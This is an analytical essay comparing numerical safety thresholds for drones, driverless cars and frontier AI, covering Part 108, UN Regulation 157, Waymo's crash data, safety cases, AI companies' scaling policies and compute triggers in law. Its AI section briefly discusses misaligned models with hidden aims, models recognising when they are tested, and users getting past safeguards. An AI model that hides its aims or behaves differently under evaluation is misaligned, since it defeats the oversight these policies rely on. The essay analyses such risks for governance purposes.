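The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make it routine to fly drones beyond the operator's sight, which until now has generally required individual permission. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet consensus standards that the FAA has accepted. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects benefits for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries, but stresses that it is important to get the safety arrangements right.

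Ryan reports that the proposal would also change right-of-way rules so that, in certain circumstances, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones flying under Part 108. A pilot could keep priority by carrying the standard broadcasting equipment (ADS-B Out) or another approved device. The change would not apply to aircraft that are arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), or over the most densely populated areas.

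This deals with the most expensive part of the problem without changing any of the numbers. A cheap, light receiver can pick up position broadcasts, so if aircraft that don't broadcast must yield to the drone, the drone may not need radar, cameras or microphones in some places. The FAA's 2022 advisory committee had already recommended a similar change for low altitudes.

*The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) describes a clash between the proposal's promise and fears about safety. Pilots' groups argue that crewed aircraft should keep their priority because they have people aboard. Some older aircraft, gliders and balloons have no electrical system to power the standard equipment, and the law has long exempted them from carrying it. Supporters reply that portable devices are now available, and that broadcasting a position makes a pilot visible to drones and to other aircraft with receivers.

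A more basic objection is that pilots can't yield to something they don't see, and ASSURE's results strongly support it. Its pilots missed the model Cub in more than half of the encounters, and when they did see it, the average distance was about 2,070 feet. A light aircraft at 100 knots and a drone at 50 knots approaching head-on would cover that distance in about 8 seconds, less than the 12-second delay in the standard case.

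ASSURE also simulated a Cessna pilot avoiding the model Cub while the Cub held its course. In the standard case, the near-collision ratio was 0.931, so the pilot prevented about 7% of near collisions. With a 3-second delay and a turn at three times the standard rate, the ratio was still 0.763. These figures are rough because the simulations produced few near collisions, but both are so far above 0.30 that more precise figures would probably exceed it too. Many delivery drones are smaller than the model Cub. Transferring the duty to the crewed aircraft would therefore offer little protection unless its pilot starts broadcasting its position or the drone can detect the aircraft without a broadcast.

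In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on the right-of-way rules and on the devices that would let pilots keep priority. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones (report GAO-26-107648).

Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication on 7 August 2025 to issue a final rule, so the deadline was 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews federal regulations had held the final rule since 10 July and had not finished reviewing it by 3 December.

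## Numerical safety tests for driverless cars, 2016 to 2026

Driverless cars are the closest example of an AI system that already serves the public and has to match a vague human standard. In UN vehicle rules, the counterpart to "well clear" is "competent and careful human driver". ASSURE had to decide which human pilots to compare drones with and how quickly those pilots react. Car regulators had to make the same decisions about drivers, and in 2020 they did so by specifying a simulated driver.

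### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The first version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes to reach a safe stopping place.

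In situations without a specific rule, the original text, as copied on the legal database Lexploria, required the car to reduce risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The amended version also forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Engineers can decide what is preventable by simulating the situation with a model driver. If the model driver avoids the collision, the automated car should too.

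The regulation offers two model drivers. The reactive driver brakes hard once a danger is clear, while the anticipating driver brakes earlier and in proportion to the danger.

| | Reactive driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger when a car cuts in | The other car is more than 0.375 metres off the centre of its lane and less than 2 seconds from a collision | The other car is moving sideways and the gap is too short for the two speeds |
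| Time to recognise the risk | 0.4 seconds | None |
| Further delay before braking | 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 seconds | 6 m/s², reached in about 0.5 seconds |

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car in the next lane cuts in front of it at 40 km/h. The gap closes at 5.56 metres per second. The reactive driver ignores the first 0.375 metres of sideways movement, because cars normally wander that much within their lane. After that, the gap shrinks in four stages.

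| Stage | Duration | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.4 seconds | 2.2 metres |
| Moving to the brake | 0.75 seconds | 4.2 metres |
| Brakes building to full force | 0.6 seconds | 2.9 metres |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.4 seconds | 0.7 metres |

The reactive driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres at the moment the other car passes the 0.375-metre mark. With only 8 metres, the cars would collide at a relative speed of about 18 km/h, and the model would class the collision as unpreventable. (This leaves out the slightly harder braking that the model allows once the other car is fully in front.)

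For cut-ins, the regulation also contains a direct requirement. The automated car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > *v* ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here *v* is the closing speed, and the clock starts when the other car's tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². In this example the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide, and the other car is 1.8 metres wide and moves sideways at 1 metre per second, that limit corresponds to a gap of 8.8 metres at the earlier 0.375-metre mark. At gaps between 8.8 and 10 metres, measured at that mark, the automated car must avoid a crash that the reactive driver would have. If the other car drifts across at less than about 0.8 metres per second, the reactive driver becomes the stricter test.

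The formula applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Outside those conditions, the regulation does not require the car to avoid every collision. Even if a collision is labelled "unpreventable", the car must still avoid it if it safely can, and automated cars are expected to prevent some collisions that the model driver could not.

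The model driver also covers sudden braking by the car in front and "cut-outs", in which that car swerves away and reveals a stationary vehicle. In the regulation's examples, for speeds up to 60 km/h, a crash in either situation counts as avoidable if the automated car is following 2 seconds behind.

### Whether the model drives like a careful person

The two model drivers can give different results for the same event. In the example, the anticipating driver reacts as soon as the other car starts to move sideways and begins braking about 0.8 seconds before the reactive driver. An engineer who uses the anticipating driver will class as preventable some collisions that the reactive driver could not avoid. The regulation accepts both models as guidance.

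The numbers were negotiated, as "well clear" was. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists a German paper from February 2020 on the reasons for the cut-in requirement, and one from two days later by OICA, the international car makers' association, on when a car should have to avoid a cut-in. It also lists "concerns" about a proposed performance model, which OICA and the European parts suppliers' association submitted in July 2021.

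*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both model drivers on 38 cut-ins recorded in a US study of everyday driving. All were near-crashes, in which the human driver had avoided a collision. One of the models generally braked later than the people had, and it crashed in three of the 38. This casts some doubt on it as a model of a "competent and careful" driver, but the sample favours the humans because it contains only events that ended without a crash. Even a perfect model of the average driver would probably crash in a few of them.

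The choice of test situations also matters. Drone engineers had an encounter model built from radar records, but Tenbrock, König and colleagues found that Regulation 157 lacked the values needed to generate test cases (*The ConScenD Dataset*, 2021). They instead extracted more than 340 suitable scenarios from recordings of real motorway traffic. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) showed that the way engineers describe a scenario in numbers can affect the result, by an amount that depends on the driver model and the test criteria. A manufacturer and a regulator could therefore both follow the regulation and disagree about whether a car passes.

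### From a formula back to words

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for cars that do all of the driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. One version, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so it cannot be in force before late January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can adapt to their own systems.

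The new rules still use a human driver as the standard but no longer include a formula. A car must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", but the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found no quantitative performance requirements. A July 2026 proposal for official guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the phrase, without presuming that any one approach is better.

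Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also states its standard in words rather than numbers. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

The move away from numerical tests has a practical reason. Regulation 157 covers motorway driving, where a few manoeuvres account for many of the dangers. A car that drives everywhere also has to deal with junctions, cyclists, school buses and police officers directing traffic, and no committee could write a formula for every such situation.

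The car industry and a consumer group both objected to the missing measurements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, told the US road safety regulator that the draft did not define the human baseline or specify how a company would show that it had matched that baseline. US manufacturers certify their own cars, so they want a test they can run themselves. Consumer Reports (2026) also asked for objective criteria, but mainly so that the regulator could hold companies to them. In its survey, 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary cars.

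### RAND's 275 million miles

The obvious alternative to a model driver is to let the cars drive and count the casualties. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far they would have to go. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human death rate they used, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* bound, showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse takes

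3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required to show they are safe, assuming no deaths. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

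Lorenzo Strigini, who had studied the same problem in software with Bev Littlewood, defended the conclusion in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He wrote that it holds if accident-free driving is the only evidence and the car and its use stay the same.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a safety test based on injuries requires less driving. In 2013, US roads had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Driverless cars could demonstrate a lower rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury.

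### Waymo's 82%

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has driven almost as many miles as RAND's figure. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, a risk ratio of 0.18.

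This is strong evidence about injuries. If comparable drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, for example, they would have about 1,080 over this distance, and Waymo would have about 194. A gap that large between counts of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance, so any serious doubt has to be about whether the comparison is fair.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo set out the company's method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They counted every crash involving a Waymo in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. For the human rate, they took police records and mileage estimates from the same areas and kept only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes. They also raised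 the human count, because US government estimates suggest that roughly a third of injury crashes are not reported to police.

That last correction favours Waymo, but not by enough to change the conclusion. If the 2026 figure also includes the correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes without it.

A more important objection is that the benchmark is the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and people in old cars without automatic brakes. A "competent and careful" driver has fewer crashes than this average, and Waymo's comparison doesn't measure how many fewer. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that beating the average is not sufficient, because a fleet could do so while shifting risk onto pedestrians or driving negligently in particular situations.

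The record is also much weaker on deaths. At the human rate in RAND's calculation, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison. RAND's shortcut also requires zero deaths, and the total depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a tally of fatal crashes involving Waymo cars would include this one. The car and its use also changed during those miles, because Waymo updated its software and moved into new cities.

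### The freeway ban

*National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that the United States has no unified federal system for certifying driverless cars, so states have the main authority over their use on the road. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco on 5 November 2026. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280.

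California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The ban applies to both of Waymo's state permits, for commercial service and for driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction incident had caused no collision or injury. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

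Both sides could be right. An injury rate counts an incident only if somebody is hurt, so a car that drives into a work zone at speed does not raise the rate if the workers are elsewhere. Aviation deals with this by counting losses of well clear, which are dangerous whether or not a collision follows. An equivalent for cars would compare the share of construction closures that a driverless car enters with the share that human drivers enter. Waymo's 82% figure does not include such a measure.

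The 82% is also an average over all kinds of driving. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on slower streets. A serious weakness on freeways would barely change the average, even though crashes at freeway speeds are more likely to kill.

Because of the ban, some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and more of them will be hurt if Waymo's freeway driving is otherwise as safe as its city driving. But the DMV had seen the same failure recur after attempts to fix it, and waiting for an injury would have been hard to justify.

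The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). By the 3/*n* bound, its cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show that they enter fewer than one in a thousand. Realistic simulations and closed tracks could supply many of those closures.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, requires developers of autonomous vehicles to produce one. It lists hazards and common mistakes in reasoning that the developer has to address, and it requires an assessment by people independent of the design team. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a list of tests to pass.

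For construction zones, part of a case might run as follows (the example is invented):

- **Claim:** the car does not enter active closures.
- **Argument:** it recognises cones, signs and work vehicles, and if it is unsure whether a lane is open, it slows down and asks a remote operator.
- **Evidence:** results from simulated and real closures, including badly marked ones, and records of how quickly operators respond.
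- **Monitoring:** the company investigates every entry into a closure and revises the argument if its explanation was wrong.

Under this approach, the Highway 101 incident would count against the claim even though nobody was hurt, which is the main advantage over an injury rate. A safety case can also cover dangers too rare to measure, and it can be used before the cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles.

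The new UN rules similarly rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). According to Sidley, manufacturers must define the conditions in which their car may drive, such as road types and weather, and show that any remaining risk in those conditions is not "unreasonable". Authorities can demand audits or further tests.

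The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules about a company's internal processes do not set a minimum level of safety, that the result depends on the judgment of whoever does the work, and that outside review doesn't remove this subjectivity. It also objects that the draft never defines "sufficient" validation, so a company could face endless demands for testing. The industry has an interest in lighter oversight, but the weakness is real, because two competent assessors could disagree about the same case, and a rejected manufacturer would not know what result would have been enough.

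Consumer Reports supports safety cases but warns that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation. The risk is greatest in the United States, where the regulator mostly investigates cars after they are on the road. A well-organised case can also rest on poor evidence. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) mentions a notation that companies use with UL 4600 to draw the links between claims and evidence, but treats producing that evidence as a separate task.

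A pass mark is easier to check and harder to dispute, because any laboratory can calculate whether a car met the cut-in formula. Manufacturers also know the requirement before they start designing. But the formula applies only to one manoeuvre by another car at a steady speed, so a car that meets it could still drive into a work zone.

Regulators can combine numerical limits with safety cases. Regulation 157 already pairs its formulas with an audit of the manufacturer's safety approach. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, set performance requirements and tests but also require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. A safety case can also contain numerical limits, such as the maximum share of road closures that a car may enter. If the manufacturer chooses that limit, the regulator still has to decide whether it is strict enough.

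## Thresholds in AI companies' policies and in law, 2023 to 2026

Developers of the most capable AI models set limits for themselves before any government regulated those models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic called these AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

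This approach was attractive because it didn't require agreement on when a model would be able to help someone build a biological weapon, or how likely that was. The company only had to test for the ability and have protections ready before a model had it. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Under the wording quoted by Koessler and colleagues, each company can define its thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or where the model will operate, and the thresholds don't have to be numerical.

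### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic's first policy contained more numbers than its later ones. It required a full round of tests at least every three months and a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company reviewed its compliance after a year and found that it had finished its latest tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer.

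The October 2024 version extended the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the results. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, and that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Both reasons are plausible, but when a company misses a limit and then relaxes it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the limit was mistaken or just inconvenient.

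In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

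The largest change came in February 2026. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a deployment gate, which allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

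Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead and has, or will soon have, a model above its threshold for automated research. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures but has not yet matched them.

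The argument has some force, but every developer can make it at the same time. An aircraft manufacturer can't get a design approved by pointing out that a competitor's is more dangerous, because the regulator holds both to the same limit. Anthropic accepts much of this point. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

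Some changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can demand an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers. An outside review is required when a report covers a model above the research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

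### Twice the rate of progress

The threshold for automated research is the closest to a numerical one in Anthropic's policy. It concerns AI systems that speed up AI development, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. The threshold is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

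Anthropic defines doubling as making two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which multiplies "effective" computing power by 9. Two normal years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold would be an 81-fold increase in one year. The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

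The company has had trouble deciding what should count. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers. In July Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but something else, such as a shortage of chips, kept the overall rate constant. Its reason was that the trend might simply continue. This definition is narrower, but it fits the stated purpose of detecting the start of runaway acceleration.

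In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below 2, thought it more likely to be too high than too low, and said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the private report, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

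The measurement is too rough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's wider estimate as about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. The threshold lies in the middle of that range, which corresponds to a 17-fold to 729-fold increase in effective computing power in a year if a normal year brings a 9-fold increase.

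Informed readers therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that it had. She works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. Zinner (2026) wrote in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by mid-July.

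On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in its report on the new Claude Mythos 5.2, it had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the report concerned a single model, while the filing concerned a trend.

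Allowing expectations to count is sensible, because by the time a trend is visible in finished models, the faster research has already happened. However, outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see the data behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

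Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this stage includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and outside review. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The policy lets Anthropic decide when to pause and when to resume.

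### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main thresholds are called High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards are needed, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

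A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of software weaknesses that matter in practice. The threshold sets no number for how many targets the model must attack, how often the attacks must succeed or how much human help is allowed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it automated their work, and that the level of assurance required of the safeguards is unclear.

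OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself is more specific. One condition is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the normal rate, so on speed alone the same acceleration could cross Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework. The first version had set a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs and interests. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies would address it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, arguing that rules for ordinary political messaging would do little against a model with that ability.

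OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the revision as clarifying the criteria for serious risks. The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so include publicly acknowledging the adjustment and checking that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic made a similar argument for its own rewrite ten months later.

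Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. "Expected harm" is a term from risk thresholds, but the definition gives no figure for probability or severity. That version also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Google's internal governance bodies review the results and the response. The first version of the framework aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, but later versions omitted this figure.

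### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

None of these thresholds defines how much danger is too much, which Koessler and colleagues want companies to decide first. They argue that setting this limit would help companies divide their safety effort consistently across different dangers and avoid committing to particular safeguards too early, since a company could use any combination that kept the risk low enough.

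A company could derive a capability threshold from such a limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model enables a mass-casualty biological attack, and that analysts estimate ten people a year would seriously try to use the model for this. If their attempts are independent, the model may add at most about 1 in 10,000 to each person's chance of success, since 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001. The capability threshold is then the level of help that would add more than that.

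Both steps are difficult. Nobody knows whether the number of people is one, ten or a hundred, and the permitted increase changes by the same factor. By the 3/*n* bound, testing the final figure would require about 30,000 volunteers, all using the model and all failing, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 succeed. Researchers can run smaller studies of single steps, such as whether novices can follow a laboratory protocol, but then they have to use judgment to combine the results.

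Koessler and colleagues acknowledge the problem and several others. A company with a numerical limit has a reason to produce low estimates. General-purpose models also have large benefits, and someone has to decide how much extra risk these justify. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. That seems right for rare catastrophes. Unreliable estimates are a much weaker objection to thresholds for common failures, such as an agent deleting files, because a company can count them.

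Two years later, the published estimates were still mostly expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February 2026 as documents that "quantify risk" across its deployed models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, makes eight claims about misaligned models (those with harmful aims of their own), including that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". It then examines specific routes to harm and lists weaknesses in its argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

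This has the structure of a safety case, and an outside expert can challenge each claim separately, as METR did with the section on automated research. But a verdict of "very unlikely" can't be compared with a limit unless someone assigns a probability to both. Aviation regulators did this for "extremely improbable" with the help of decades of accident records, which AI developers don't have.

### Grading the frameworks

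*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the published policies of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations and a reason.

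Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table shows how this "peer ceiling" compares with the median in each area.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
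| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy ordinary arrangements from other industries. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis, so copying competitors would help least there. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Their policies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

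Stelling and colleagues look for paired thresholds, where a measurement of the safeguards must reach one value once a measurement of danger reaches another. For example, a company might specify that once a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, its filters must stop a stated share of expert attempts to bypass them. Existing policies were usually vaguer about the safeguards than about the danger, and many promised to develop protections later. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" also made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its word.

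The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company with good practices and a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues say that the grades involve judgment. All six worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper by one of them, Siméon Campos, and others. A low percentage therefore means that a policy falls far short of one demanding ideal. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable because anyone can check the policies for a number.

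The grades also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the 34% doesn't apply to the new version. That version would probably score higher on transparency and outside review and lower on firm commitments.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

Lawmakers needed a test that a company could apply before anyone had measured a model's abilities. They chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For the main stage of training, a common approximation is

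operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 16.7 trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 10²⁶ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives the model's developer extra duties. The developer can argue that the model is an exception. The European Commission can change the threshold, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

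In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure later that year in SB 53, its law on frontier AI. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning in the count and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature also used the 10²⁶ figure in the RAISE Act.

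Koessler and colleagues consider compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine further. It suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The filter should err towards catching too many models, because later tests can clear harmless models but can't catch dangerous ones that the filter missed.

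Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these laws assume developers will make AI more capable by enlarging the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers were already improving models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. Computing power that customers use after release does not count towards the training total.

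Anthropic's disclosure on 4 December 2026 posed a harder problem for the laws' compute thresholds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many had used "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). According to the same post, an Anthropic researcher confirmed that the total includes the later stages of training.

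Under California's definition, those models are not frontier models. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework if it had trained even one larger model, and the statement does not rule that out. But it would not have to publish the report required before each new frontier model's release for the smaller models, however capable they were. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another developer might not.

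The EU's threshold is harder to avoid, because a model would have to use less than a tenth of 10²⁶ operations to fall below it. "Considerably less" could mean half, which is above the EU's threshold, or a twentieth, which is below it. But both thresholds will become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If a given ability takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations today and methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example, the same ability would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations next year, below California's threshold, and about 5.6 × 10²⁴ after three years, below the EU's.

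Lowering the compute threshold would bring capable models back in, but also more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. California's law partly addresses this by requiring a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The threshold is also hard to enforce, because a regulator has to get the true compute figure from the developer. Kaplan notes that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high.

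The disclosure was a reply to a proposal for a different measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample. If that probability is always 1 in 8, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. Each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone.

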